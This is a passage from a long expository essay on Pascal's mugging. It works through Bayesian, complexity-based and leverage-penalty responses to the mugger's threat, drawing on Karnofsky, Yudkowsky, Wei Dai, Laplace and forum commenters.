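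Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to supply a reason from ordinary statistics. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) begins with ratings. The website BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. One five-star review lifts a new beer to only 3.78, while a hundred lift it to 4.88. Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose your experience of life gives you a normal distribution, or bell curve, for the value of the things you might do, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone now estimates that a certain action is worth X, and the error in this estimate is also normal, with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule combines the two by averaging the means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

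adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1)

An estimate of 10 is adjusted to 9.9 if its error is 0.1, so you can take it almost literally. It is adjusted to 5 if the error is 1, and to about 0.1 if the error is 10.

Karnofsky thinks the mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets s = X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1), or just under 1/X. He contrasts this with the common practice of assuming that a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplying X by the remaining 0.01%.

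| Claimed value X | 0.0001 × X | X / (X² + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A threat to harm one person should therefore carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, and a threat to harm a hundred should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3^^^3, so the formula expresses Clough's intuition.

The formula works because of the bell curve. When the error is as large as the claim, the mugger's words are only 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as if it is 0, so they hardly affect the result. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior, and the density of a normal prior falls very quickly. At X = 100 it is e^−5,000 of its peak, or about 10^−2,171. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on charitable giving, agreed in the comments that one should adjust estimates towards a prior, but he denied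 that the right prior for the mugger is normal or log-normal. Karnofsky thought such a curve more reasonable here than Ord did, and said that most of his own arguments did not depend on it.

Karnofsky's result for the mugger does depend on the bell curve. Suppose an agent is almost sure of the bell curve but gives a chance of 1 in 10^30 that the mugger can do what he says. That chance alone contributes 10^−30 × X to the expected value, which grows with X as before. The actions of a lifetime are good evidence about what ordinary actions achieve, but they cannot rule out an action of another kind with a confidence of 3^^^3 to 1. Karnofsky wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than his formal framework. His adjustment is a sensible warning against rough estimates of what a charity achieves, but it does not show that an ideal reasoner should refuse the mugger.

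### One decider and N victims

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested instead that disasters with many victims have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. He did not assume that such disasters are improbable. Yudkowsky at first took this for another arbitrary penalty. Only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, called it provable did he see the point, which is that if N people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's fate.

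Imagine a prison with a thousand inmates and one guard, who can kill them all by pressing a button. You know that you are one of these 1,001 people but not which one. Your chance of being the guard is 1/1,001, so the expected number of other people whose lives you control is 1,000/1,001, just under one. With a million inmates it is 1,000,000/1,000,001, and it stays below one however large the prison is.

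Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this the leverage penalty and allows for some shared responsibility. If up to ten people can jointly decide a fate, and up to ten decisions can affect each fate, the chance that a random person has such influence over N others is at most 100/N. In the last section's example, the simple penalty of 1/N reduces a probability of 10^−146 to 10^−146/N. The expected loss from refusing is then 10^−146 lives, whatever N is. At five million dollars a life, that is 5 × 10^−140 dollars, so the agent keeps its five dollars.

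The penalty also allows the nuclear physicists of the 1940s to conclude that they could endanger everyone alive. There were about two billion people then, so the prior chance of being one of the few with that power was very small, but what a physicist saw in the laboratory was enough evidence to overcome it. Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation for the whole human future. Suppose that the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion people who have lived so far will decide whether this happens. He puts the prior chance of having that much influence at about 10^−68. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Since hardly anyone in that long future would see a twenty-first-century street, seeing one is strong evidence that you live at the beginning.

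Leverage alone is not enough. If the probability were exactly 1/N, five dollars would save one life on average, which is a bargain. The agent could even haggle and offer a penny for N/500 lives. There would also be infinitely many hypotheses, one for each N, each of which added one expected life to the total. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty:

Σ 2^−K(N) × (1/N) × N = Σ 2^−K(N) ≤ 1, summed over all N

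The sum stays finite because the weights of programs add up to at most 1, provided that no complete program is the beginning of another.

### Victims who know, giant minds and pigs

The Solomonoff prior contains no factor of 1/N for leverage. A program that simulates the decider and all the victims must also specify whose observations to print. Picking out an arbitrary one of N victims takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the prior by about 1/N. But the decider can be the easiest person in that world to pick out, because "the person whom the mugger addresses" may take only a few dozen bits to specify. One commenter concluded that Yudkowsky would have to abandon or modify Solomonoff induction.

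The same commenter had the mugger add that he will tell his victims they are victims. Nobody has told the listener this, so if the story is true, he must be the decider. Yudkowsky had already replied that most minds in such a world would be victims, whatever they knew about themselves. His reply works if the agent should reason as though it were drawn at random from everyone who exists. On that view, the chance of having the decider's experiences in a world with N victims is about 1/N, and the mugger's addition does not change it.

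Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way in anthropics, the study of what to infer from one's own existence and position. The assumption leads to physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. You are among the first hundred billion or so humans. A random human would be more likely to be this early if there were never going to be many more, so your position is evidence that humanity will end soon. Many people reject this argument. The self-indication assumption, which Bostrom raised in the thread, blocks it by making a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. In the mugging, this multiplies the probability by N and exactly cancels the leverage penalty.

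A mugger can also threaten something other than a huge number of people. One reader imagined him threatening a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3^^^^3 people, and another imagined him threatening to build a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. An argument about which person the listener might have been does not apply to the pigs, because a pig could hardly be considering a demand for five dollars. In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested counting points in the network of causes and effects instead of people. This covers the pigs, and it covers the giant mind if such a mind needs a correspondingly huge number of parts. It does not cover a mugger who threatens 3^^^^3 units of disutility without saying how he will produce them, unless an outcome's value can grow only in proportion to the amount of matter or the number of events in it.

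A reader of *Pascal’s Muggle* found a subtler way round the penalty. In the reader's example, a Matrix Lord runs simulated civilisations one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars and offers in return to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so being the decider lowers the probability by a factor of only a billion, while a googolplex specks are at stake. This avoids the penalty because many deciders affect the same people. But if nearly everyone refuses, each simulation eventually receives a speck for every refusal in the googolplex simulations before it, and its inhabitants share them. If there is a limit to how badly off one person can be, the later specks make almost no difference and the counting argument holds again.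 The penalty therefore needs a limit on the value at stake in each life, though not on the total.

### Evidence that can never be enough

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener refuses because a leverage penalty makes the claim's prior probability one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky. The listener now believes that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, but still not that he will save a googolplex people. Overcoming this prior would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that the strongest evidence a human brain could take in over a century has a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), "at the absurdly most", which is far too small to overcome odds of a googolplex to one.

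A few days later, the listener is at work in a physics institute, where a colleague has found simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The listener rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people now on Earth could bring this about or prevent it. Here the penalty interferes with science, although it does not strictly require him to reject the equations. He could accept them and conclude that humanity will never use dark energy this way, or that someone else will decide whether it does. But he would be confident of this at odds of about a googolplex to one, without having learned anything about humanity's prospects.

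Yudkowsky found a partial answer. The torn sky is at least a billion times more probable if the mugger has his powers than if he doesn't, so a prior of 1/N rises to about 10^9/N. Multiplying this by N gives an expected billion lives, so the listener pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. The value of paying is proportional to the strength of the evidence and does not depend on N. A penalty on the story's complexity raises the amount of evidence the mugger must provide, whatever the size of N. In the example with odds of 10^−146, he would need to provide about 465 bits before it was worth paying him five dollars. That behaviour is sensible, but Yudkowsky thought the reasoning "overly clever". He was uneasy about someone who stares at a hole in the sky and still gives the mugger only about a billion in N chance of telling the truth.

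His mugger has a strong reply. If you admit that you would believe him after seeing the sky tear, and if the strongest evidence a person can receive has a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), then by Bayes' rule your probability before seeing it cannot have been much lower than 10^−(10^26). With N = 3^^^3, that probability is more than enough to make you pay at once. The argument is valid against an agent that always updates by Bayes' rule. Such an agent cannot both have a prior low enough to refuse every threat of this size made without evidence and be convinced by a torn sky.

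Yudkowsky avoids this problem by giving up perfect consistency. If he saw the sky tear, he would conclude that he had miscalculated his prior, and would revise it as well as update on the evidence. He argues that an agent with limited computing power has to allow for such mistakes, but that the mugger must show the evidence, not just ask the listener to imagine it. This describes a sensible person well, but an ideal reasoner could not follow it as a rule. Yudkowsky thought a combined penalty on leverage and complexity was the best proposal available, but he later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

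Philosophers call an agent reckless if it gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The reply that the mugger is almost certainly lying is called dogmatism. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends dogmatism as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but concedes that a prior that penalises large utilities would still allow some long-shot gambles.

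### Weighing people by how hard they are to find

Yudkowsky could picture a reality in which his combined penalty would be literally correct, based on the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. Each program would have a share of reality that depended on its length. That share would be divided among everything in the program's world, so each of N people would be only 1/N as real.

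The cryptographer Wei Dai had made a related proposal in 2007 that discounted the value of people rather than the probability of the threat. He weighted each person by algorithmic complexity, the length of the program for the person's universe plus the number of bits needed to locate the person within it. Everyone in a universe shares the weight of its program, and the weights of their location codes add up to at most 1, so together they count for no more than the universe's own prior. Adding victims therefore cannot increase the total without limit.

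An agent must not apply the same discount twice. If the probability of the threat already includes the length of the universe's program, only the location codes should count towards value. Suppose it takes 100 bits to locate an ordinary person in our world, which gives that person a weight of 2^−100, or about 10^−30. The mugger's N victims have a combined weight of at most 1, so they count for at most 10^30 ordinary people, whatever N is. If the threat has a probability of 10^−146, the expected loss is at most 10^−116 ordinary lives, and the agent refuses. Unlike the Muggle, the agent can still be convinced by seeing the sky tear open, because the discount doesn't affect its beliefs.

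Dai thought a person's location might affect how much concern they deserve, by analogy with quantum mechanics. If a measurement splits the universe into branches of unequal weight, people in the heavier branch seem to deserve more concern. He also noted that without some discount the expected utilities do not converge. Yudkowsky asked whether his own life became less valuable as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai said that it did, but that everyone else's life lost value by the same factor, so no choice would change. Yudkowsky then imagined building a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him, so that a very simple program could find him. Dai admitted that this was a more serious problem, but said it might matter less than it seemed because the arrow would make Yudkowsky's neighbours more valuable by almost the same factor.

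That reply deals with the neighbours, but people on the other side of the world would still count for less because nobody had built them an arrow. The measure does protect the agent from the mugger, who cannot raise the combined weight of his victims above 1 however many arrows he builds. Pigs don't help him either, because they also need location codes. The giant mind is still a problem because it is one being with one location code. If its death can be as bad as 3^^^^3 deaths, a weight of 2^−100 leaves the expected loss practically unchanged. Dai himself said that his measure gave intuitive results in many situations but not all, and that the whole approach might be wrong.

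## How a motive to lie lowers the posterior, and how far it can

Most people who refuse the mugger think he wants five dollars and would say anything to get it. They don't consider program lengths or leverage. Probability theory has a standard way to account for such a motive, which goes back about two centuries to a problem about witnesses and lotteries.

### A witness with money on number 79

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn containing 1,000 numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness reports that it is number 79. Experience has shown that this witness lies one time in ten. Laplace asks how probable it is that 79 was drawn.

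The chance that 79 comes up and the witness says so is 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000. For a false report of 79, another number has to come up (999/1,000), the witness has to lie (1/10), and he has to pick 79 for his lie. If he has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another, he picks 79 with probability 1/999, so the chance of a false report of 79 is 1/10,000. True reports of 79 are therefore nine times as common as false ones, and this one is 90% likely to be true.

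Now suppose that the witness has bet heavily on 79 and expects the news of a win to improve his credit. His lies will name 79 far more often. Laplace tries one lie in nine:

| How often a lie names 79 | True report of 79 | False report of 79 | Probability that 79 came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 999 | 9/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 1 time in 9 | 9/10,000 | 111/10,000 | 9/120 = 7.5% |
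| Every time | 9/10,000 | 999/10,000 | 9/1,008 ≈ 0.9% |

The last row comes from another of his examples, in which the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness reports a white one. A witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white", so the calculation is the same as for a witness who always says 79 when he lies.

The bet also gives the witness a reason to tell the truth if 79 comes up. Laplace allows for this by raising the probability of a true report from 9/10 to 1, which changes the middle result only from 9/120 (7.5%) to 10/121 (about 8.3%). The change is small because the probability of a true report could rise by no more than a ninth, whereas the bet made a false report 111 times more probable.

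A motive to lie lowers the posterior by making the false report more probable. An event's improbability alone does not discredit a witness. In the first row, a one-in-a-thousand event ends up 90% probable, and the posterior would be the same with a million numbers in the urn, because a liar would have more wrong numbers to choose from. In the last row, the size of the urn matters much more. With one white ball in a million, the probability that Laplace's witness is telling the truth is only 9/1,000,008, or about 1 in 111,000.

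Even the worst possible motive has a limited effect here. If a witness is so desperate that he would announce 79 whatever came up, his announcement is equally probable whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the posterior stays at the prior of 1 in 1,000. The posterior falls below the prior only if the witness is less likely to announce 79 when it has come up than when it hasn't. Laplace also gives an example of this, with two numbers in the urn and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten. When this witness announces number 1, the probability that it was drawn falls from 1/2 to 4/10.

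### Laplace's answer to Pascal

Laplace used the interested witness against Pascal's wager, in a version by a mathematician named Craig. Witnesses declare, on divine authority, that anyone who conforms to a certain thing will enjoy an infinite number of happy lives. Laplace lets the numbers in an urn, from 1 to n, stand for the possible numbers of happy lives. Liars have the strongest interest in announcing the highest number, and he supposes that half of their lies do so. If f is the probability that the witness lies, then the probability that n is the true number, given that he has announced it, is less than

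1 / (1 + n × f / 2)

Multiplying this probability by n lives gives an expected reward of less than 2/f. For a witness who lies one time in ten, the expected reward stays below 20 happy lives, however large n is. As n increases, the witness's credibility falls just fast enough to offset the larger promise. Laplace writes that in the infinite case "infinity would disappear from the product".

This answers the mugger as well only if two assumptions hold. The first is that every number has the same chance, 1/n, as in the urn, which offsets the factor of n in the promise. The second is that the mugger has a motive to lie, which only keeps the testimony from overriding that small prior, whereas a disinterested witness's word would override it.

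If the highest number instead has a fixed chance of one in a billion, however large it is, the same witness's report raises its probability to about 2 in 100 million. That probability does not fall as the number grows, so the expected reward increases without limit. The Solomonoff prior behaves much like this for large numbers with short descriptions. In the last section's illustration, specifying 3^^^^3 added only 30 bits to the hypothesis, which lowered its prior probability by a factor of about a billion.

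### Suspicion that grows with the number

In the mugger's case, N corresponds to number 79 and the five dollars to the bet. Some commenters under *Pascal's Mugging* complained that the puzzle leaves out how attractive large numbers are to liars. One wrote that the simplicity of 3^^^^3 supports both hypotheses, because a philosopher after easy money would also be likely to choose that number. Another pointed out that a higher number is more useful to a dishonest mugger.

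A commenter named Polymeron developed this into a proposed solution. Polymeron conceded that if muggers make their threats for private reasons unrelated to how the listener makes decisions, the listener should do the calculation and pay if it favours paying. But a real mugger may know or guess that the listener multiplies probabilities by numbers of victims, so the listener should ask why he said 3^^^3 and not 1967. A number that seems designed to overwhelm the calculation is evidence that he is trying to exploit it, and 4^^^4 would be stronger evidence. Polymeron proposed that this suspicion grows faster than the threat, so that beyond some number every larger claim makes paying a worse bet. Polymeron also suggested testing an artificial agent by giving it larger and larger claims and checking that the expected value of paying eventually falls.

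The first half of this is right. A listener should be more confident that the man is lying if he says "3^^^^3" than if he says a number that nobody would pick to impress a calculating agent. But the second half requires that confidence to grow extraordinarily fast as the number increases. Another commenter noted that a listener could be certain of the lie to within 1/√(3^^^3) and still have far too much doubt. With N victims and a probability of 1/√N that the threat is real, the expected loss is √N lives. To keep the expected loss from growing, that probability has to shrink at least as fast as 1/N, and Polymeron gave no calculation to show that it would.

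### Half a threat a minute

HopeFox, another commenter, thought Polymeron had made a good point but had not solved the problem. The probability that a person who wants money will try a Pascal's mugging cannot be more than 1, so HopeFox imagines that it is 1. Muggers mob the listener at the front door, chain letters fill the mailbox, and pop-ups on the computer warn that 3^^^^3 people will die unless the listener clicks a link. A false threat arrives every couple of minutes, or 0.5 a minute. Genuine threats, from beings outside the Matrix who would carry them out, arrive at a tiny rate x. The probability that any particular threat is genuine is then

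x / (0.5 + x) ≈ 2x

If 2x × 3^^^^3 is anywhere near 1, HopeFox sees no alternative to paying. Studying the psychology of liars does not change x. More liars make the genuine threat harder to identify but no less likely to occur.

The number of liars matters less than one might expect. Suppose a threat takes ten seconds to utter, so a listener can hear at most six a minute. If nearly all of them are false, and x is the expected number of genuine threats per minute, the probability that a given threat is genuine is about x/6. For a listener who hears one false threat in a century, which has about 53 million minutes, the probability is about 53 million times x. Although the first listener has vastly more reason to be suspicious, the two probabilities differ by a factor of only about 300 million. The first listener's mugger could make up for that by adding nine digits to the number in his threat.

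The listener also shouldn't treat these many threats as corroborating one another. Laplace considers two witnesses, truthful nine times in ten and seven times in ten, who both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. If they have not conspired and have no favourite number, the probability that number 2 was drawn is 2,079/2,080, because two independent liars would rarely name the same wrong number. If both have bet on number 2 and name it whenever they lie, the probability is only 17.5%. Muggers who all say "3^^^^3" are like the second pair, since each has the same reason to choose a short expression for a huge number.

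Polymeron answered that a threat credible enough to worry about is no longer a Pascal's mugging. But HopeFox's threats are not credible in any ordinary sense, since x can be arbitrarily small if N is large enough. Polymeron then turned from the liars to what a mugger who really had the power would want, and persuaded HopeFox on that point.

### A floor under the posterior

HopeFox's argument concerns one steady stream of threats. The general limit, derived here from Bayes' rule, does not depend on how often liars speak or how they choose their numbers. Let S be the sincere threat with a particular N, and let E be the event that the listener hears the mugger's words. By the definition of conditional probability,

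P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E)

The denominator is a probability, so it is at most 1. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot make the result smaller, and so

P(S | E) ≥ P(S and E) = P(S) × P(E | S)

The posterior probability that the threat is sincere is never below the prior probability that a sincere mugger exists and says these words. The posterior equals that prior divided by P(E), the total probability of hearing these words, whether from a sincere mugger or a liar. Suspicion of liars lowers the posterior only by raising P(E), which cannot exceed 1, the value at which the agent was already certain it would hear these words.

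In the running example, with N = 3^^^^3, the lie takes 50 bits and the sincere threat takes 535, including 30 bits for the number in each, so the odds of the sincere threat are still about 1 in 10^146. At 50 bits, the agent assigns a probability of about 1 in 10^15 to a liar choosing these words. If the agent were as suspicious as possible, it would expect every liar to say exactly this. The lie would then take 0 bits, and the odds would fall to 2^−535, about 1 in 10^161.

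In this example, even extreme suspicion makes the sincere threat at most 10^15 times less probable. At five million dollars a life, that raises the break-even N from 10^140 to 10^155, which the mugger can offset by adding fifteen digits to N. His words can also count against the sincere threat, as the words of Laplace's unreliable witness did, but only slightly. A sincere mugger would use them one time in 32, so they can make the threat at most 32 times less probable than it was before he spoke.

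The proof does not depend on these particular figures. One commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* put the probability of the literal threat above 1/2^(10^50), arguing that anyone can describe the scenario in far fewer than 10^50 bits. If that is also a lower limit for P(S and E), the posterior cannot fall below it, however suspicious we are of the mugger. A power tower of five threes is much larger than 2^(10^50).

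The limit also applies to muggers with a record of keeping their word. Another reader imagined one who had made several small threats and had always kept his word. A sceptic replied that an old acquaintance was enormously more likely to have developed a brain disease that made him lie than to have acquired the power to break reality and still want spare change. The answer was that "enormously higher probability is not 1", which is correct. Such explanations can account for almost all of the probability of the mugger's words and still leave a small remainder, which is multiplied by N.

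An agent cannot be highly suspicious, in this sense, of every new and larger number, though Polymeron might reply that it should be. Its probabilities of hearing the various numbers add up to at most 1, so an agent that is 90% sure of hearing 3^^^^3 has only 10% left for all the others. Because the list of possible numbers is infinite, the probability of hearing a particular one must eventually become very small, even if liars strongly prefer large numbers. The last section's floor used this limit, which is why it was higher than the present one for numbers without a pattern. The present floor is cruder, but it holds for any Bayesian agent, whatever its prior.

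It also shows what Polymeron's conclusion would require. For the expected loss to stay below some fixed amount as N grows, P(S) × P(E | S) has to fall at least as fast as 1/N. Neither factor involves liars. The first falls fast enough if the agent applies a leverage penalty. The second would if beings with greater power were correspondingly less likely to ask for five dollars. If neither happens, knowing that con men like large numbers will not keep the agent's expected loss bounded.

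### A prior for facing an opponent

If the ordinary prior cannot make an agent suspicious enough, perhaps it should use another one when someone may be trying to exploit it. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a tentative online post, suggests looking for such a prior. Its starting point is that people can often tell an honest opportunity from a swindle, such as an email from a supposed Nigerian prince who needs an advance payment. Most discussions of the mugging try to decide which tiny probabilities to ignore. The post proposes to begin with a general theory of how to detect an opponent and then apply it to the mugger. It lists three properties that the new prior should probably have:

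- When there is no opponent, it reduces to the universal prior, which is another name for Solomonoff's.
- It severely penalises an attack by a less intelligent opponent, and the penalty increases with the difference in intelligence.
- It treats an attack by a vastly more intelligent opponent just like a situation with no opponent.

A clumsy mugger would leave with nothing, while a brilliant one would get the money without the victim noticing. This describes human fraud fairly well, but the post gives no formula. One commenter objected that no new prior is needed because Solomonoff's already includes a great many opponents. A con man who studies his victim and picks the most effective number is a computable process, so some program describes him. The hypothesis that the mugger is a con man gains weight relative to its rivals as he behaves like one. The commenter thought the real difficulty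 was that nobody can compute the prior, which makes it equally useless with or without an opponent.

The objection is right about ideal reasoners. If an agent's prior already covers opponents, Bayes' rule determines how suspicious it should become when it meets one. Replacing the prior at that moment means abandoning Bayes' rule, which can cost the agent money even when it can check the claim. Suppose the agent believes that if a certain stranger asks for a loan, he has a 1 in 10 chance of repaying it. A bookmaker sells it a $10 ticket that pays $100 if the stranger asks and repays, with a refund if he never asks. The stranger asks, the agent decides that he is an opponent, and under its new prior the chance of repayment is 1 in 1,000. It now sells the ticket back for ten cents. The agent would lose $9.90 this way every time the stranger asked, even though it had already taken his request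 into account when it bought the ticket.

Even an agent that accepts such losses would not be safe from the mugger, because the first property prevents it from being completely certain that its opponent is less intelligent. Suppose it allows a 1 in 10^30 chance that the opponent is at least as intelligent as itself, and in that case uses the universal prior, which gives a sincere threat a probability of 10^−146. The total probability of a sincere threat is then at least 10^−176, and the mugger needs only thirty more digits. To be immune, the agent would have to assign zero probability to facing such an opponent, and then no evidence could correct a mistake.

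The third property makes matters worse. A being that runs our world from outside is presumably far more intelligent than anyone in it, so if the mugger's story is true, he is one of the opponents that the new prior does not penalise at all. The penalty could apply to his claim only because he is probably a con man, but the expected loss comes from the case in which he isn't.

Something like the third property seems unavoidable for an agent that can compute its predictions. An opponent who can run the agent's program can produce the sequence from Putnam's argument, which contradicts the agent's prediction at every step, so no computable prior is safe against every opponent. Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor avoids this problem, but the commenter who defended it added that its user would also need to know that nothing else in the universe had a comparably powerful computer, and saw no justification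 for assuming this.

Another commenter under *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* proposed a rule that gives bets of value X a prior that shrinks in proportion to 1/X. This is strong enough to offset a growing N because it acts on P(S) directly. It doesn't involve detecting an opponent, and it resembles the Anti-Mugging Axiom of 2010, which limits the product of probability and utility. However, the rule makes an agent's beliefs about the world depend on what the agent values. If a mugger threatens to build a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs, an agent that cares about pigs would have to consider the farm almost infinitely less probable than an agent that doesn't care about them would, even though both have the same evidence.

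## Whether a being with such power would ask for five dollars

A liar might make the threat because five dollars is worth having and lying takes little effort, but it is much harder to see why someone who really could kill N people would want the money. Polymeron, the commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* who wanted suspicion to grow with the number, also raised this difficulty. A person who can kill one other person might well want five dollars, but someone who can torture 3^^^3 people from beyond the Matrix has all the money he could want, and could probably make more out of nothing. If he wants to see somebody give in to a threat, he could create a person who is sure to do so. If he cares about this listener in particular, he should be able to predict the answer without asking. Another commenter added that he could alter the listener's mind so that it wanted to pay. A third knew the puzzle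 as the "What does God need with a starship?" problem, after a question Captain Kirk asks a supposed god in the 1989 film *Star Trek V*.

Human behaviour also suggests that a being with such power would be unlikely to ask for five dollars. One reader remarked that someone who goes to great lengths for a nickel is probably not the billionaire Warren Buffett. Another thought it just possible that a person would kill a few hundred people for five dollars, because destroying a train takes little effort, but expected the probability to fall quickly as the number of victims rose. A third said that people who threaten a whole city want enormous sums, recognition, or to make a political or religious statement.

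It is also unclear why the mugger would carry out his threat. The listener will never know whether the N people died, so the mugger gains nothing by killing them. One commenter doubted that a being would survive for long if it spent its resources on punishments nobody could verify. Another argued that even a being with real power would do better to exaggerate that power tenfold or a hundredfold and ask for six dollars, or ten. Someone replied that a liar can make up any number, and that a being who really can kill 3^^^3 people has no need to lie.

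If a being with these powers is less likely than an ordinary man to demand five dollars, then the demand is evidence that the mugger lacks them. A commenter drew this conclusion, and it is correct, but it helps the listener less than one might expect. Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 10^−150 that the man has the power. Suppose also that a being with the power would make this threat one time in a billion, and would mean it, while an ordinary man would make it one time in a million. Hearing the threat then lowers the probability that the man has the power from 10^−150 to 10^−153. But it raises the probability that he has the power and would make this threat in earnest from 10^−159 to 10^−153, because if he has the power, he must be one of the few such beings who make petty threats. If a life is valued at five million dollars, paying the five dollars breaks even when the mugger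 threatens N = 10^147 lives.

### The argument in symbols

HopeFox, whom Polymeron persuaded on this point, stated the argument with two functions:

- f(N) is the probability that somebody has the power to kill N people on demand.
- g(N) is the probability that somebody with that power would threaten to use it unless he got five dollars.

The threat matters only if he means it, so let g(N) cover that too. The product f(N) × g(N) is then the prior probability of a genuine threat of this size, and N × f(N) × g(N) is the expected number of deaths that it represents. HopeFox conceded that f(N) may shrink slowly for numbers with short descriptions, such as 3^^^^3 and 4^^^^4. But g(N) should shrink at a rate of about 1/N, because the more power someone has, the less likely he is to make so petty a threat. In that case

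N × f(N) × g(N) = N × f(N) × (1/N) = f(N),

which goes to zero as N grows. HopeFox thought g(N) might fall even faster, since a mightier mugger is also more likely to reward refusal or punish compliance.

The conclusion depends on the likelihood of such a request falling as 1/N, and the human examples do not support that rate. They suggest that rich people rarely bother with nickels, but a man with $100 billion is hardly a thousand times less likely to pick one up than a man with $100 million. Neither needs the nickel, and either would pick it up only from habit or for amusement. Once someone has more money than he can use, further wealth should make little difference to how often he does something petty.

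Another commenter proposed a general rule that does give the right rate. If an agent must give up x units of utility for a supposedly much larger benefit y, it should multiply the probability of the benefit by x/y. For example, we believe a seller who offers an apple for 50 cents, but not one who offers apples to everybody on Earth for $3.50. If p is the probability before the adjustment, the expected benefit becomes p × (x/y) × y = p × x. This is less than x whenever p is less than 1, so the agent refuses however large y is. Demanding a larger sum doesn't help the mugger either, because p × x stays below x for every x. However, an agent who applied the rule strictly would also refuse a cheap vaccine. The commenter would apply it less strictly the better one understands the situation, which makes it a rule of thumb for judging strange offers.

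The online post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* instead looks for the decline in f(N), which seems to be the probability of exactly N victims. The post assumes that f(N) falls with every increase in N, so each number from 1 to N is at least as probable as N itself. Since these probabilities add up to at most 1, f(N) can be at most 1/N. This resembles Laplace's urn, in which every number has the same small chance. The post acknowledges that a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity does not fall steadily. Such a prior makes 10^1,000 far more probable than a typical 900-digit number.

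### A petty motive needs few bits

Under the Solomonoff prior, f(N) × g(N) cannot fall as fast as HopeFox needs. The proof, worked out here from the definitions, has four steps:

1. Take a program that generates everything the listener has observed, within a larger world that has room for finite computations of any size. It includes a being who demands five dollars, threatens to kill N people, and kills them if he does not get the money. Only the part that calculates N depends on N, and its shortest version has K(N) bits. Let c be the length of everything else, including the being's motive. The program then has K(N) + c bits.
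2. The weight of this program is 2^−(K(N) + c). In its world, a being has the power to kill N people and makes the threat in earnest. The prior probability of that combination is f(N) × g(N), which is at least the weight of any one program in which it occurs. Hence f(N) × g(N) ≥ 2^−c × 2^−K(N).
3. Multiply both sides by N, which gives N × f(N) × g(N) ≥ 2^−c × N × 2^−K(N).
4. Let N_k be the number written as a 3, then k arrows, then another 3. Like 10^k, it takes only a few more bits to describe than k does, so 2^−K(N_k) is at least d/k² for some fixed positive d. The right-hand side in step 3 is therefore at least 2^−c × d × N_k/k².

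As k goes from 1 to 4, k² goes from 1 to 16, while N_k goes from 27 to 3^^^^3. The constants 2^−c and d may be extremely small, but they stay the same while N_k/k² grows without limit. So for these numbers, N × f(N) × g(N) eventually exceeds any bound instead of going to zero.

In the running example, c is 505 bits, including the description of the wish for five dollars. For g(N) to equal 1/N, describing that wish alone would have to take log₂ N bits, which is about 500 when N is 10^150 and too large a number for anyone to write out when N is 3^^^^3. Yet the same short description works for every N. The example may make petty motives too easy to describe, but if the motive took another 100 bits, the odds of the sincere threat would fall from 10^−146 to 10^−176, and the mugger could make up the difference by adding thirty digits to N.

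The psychological argument assumes that a mugger who names a larger number must be a more powerful being. This is reasonable if his resources are limited, because killing more people uses more of them, and hardly anyone would use up a galaxy to punish a stranger for keeping five dollars. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* contrasts this case with one with unlimited resources. There, the difficulty of writing a program that tortures n people depends on the complexity of n, not its size. Yudkowsky's mugger belongs to the second case, because his story requires an outside world that can run finite computations of any size. He is no more powerful when he says "3^^^^3" than when he says "a million". Someone that powerful may be very unlikely to ask for five dollars at all, but this lowers the probability of his claim by the same factor whatever number he names.

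He might also want the money for reasons other than what it can buy. The Matrix Lord in *Pascal's Muggle* makes his offer "Just for fun", a motive he could have however wealthy he was. In the original post, Yudkowsky asks whether he should worry about an "Unseen Magical Prankster" who takes the post literally. The prankster would have a reason to ask for exactly five dollars, because that is the sum in the post.

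### Pettiness as an extra assumption

An agent could still add HopeFox's view to its prior as a law of psychology. But it would not be enough for the law to require that N × f(N) × g(N) goes to zero. If the mugger recites 1,000 random digits, g(N) is tiny even for a being who loves petty threats, but this does not protect the listener, because K(N) cancels from the odds once the mugger has said the number.

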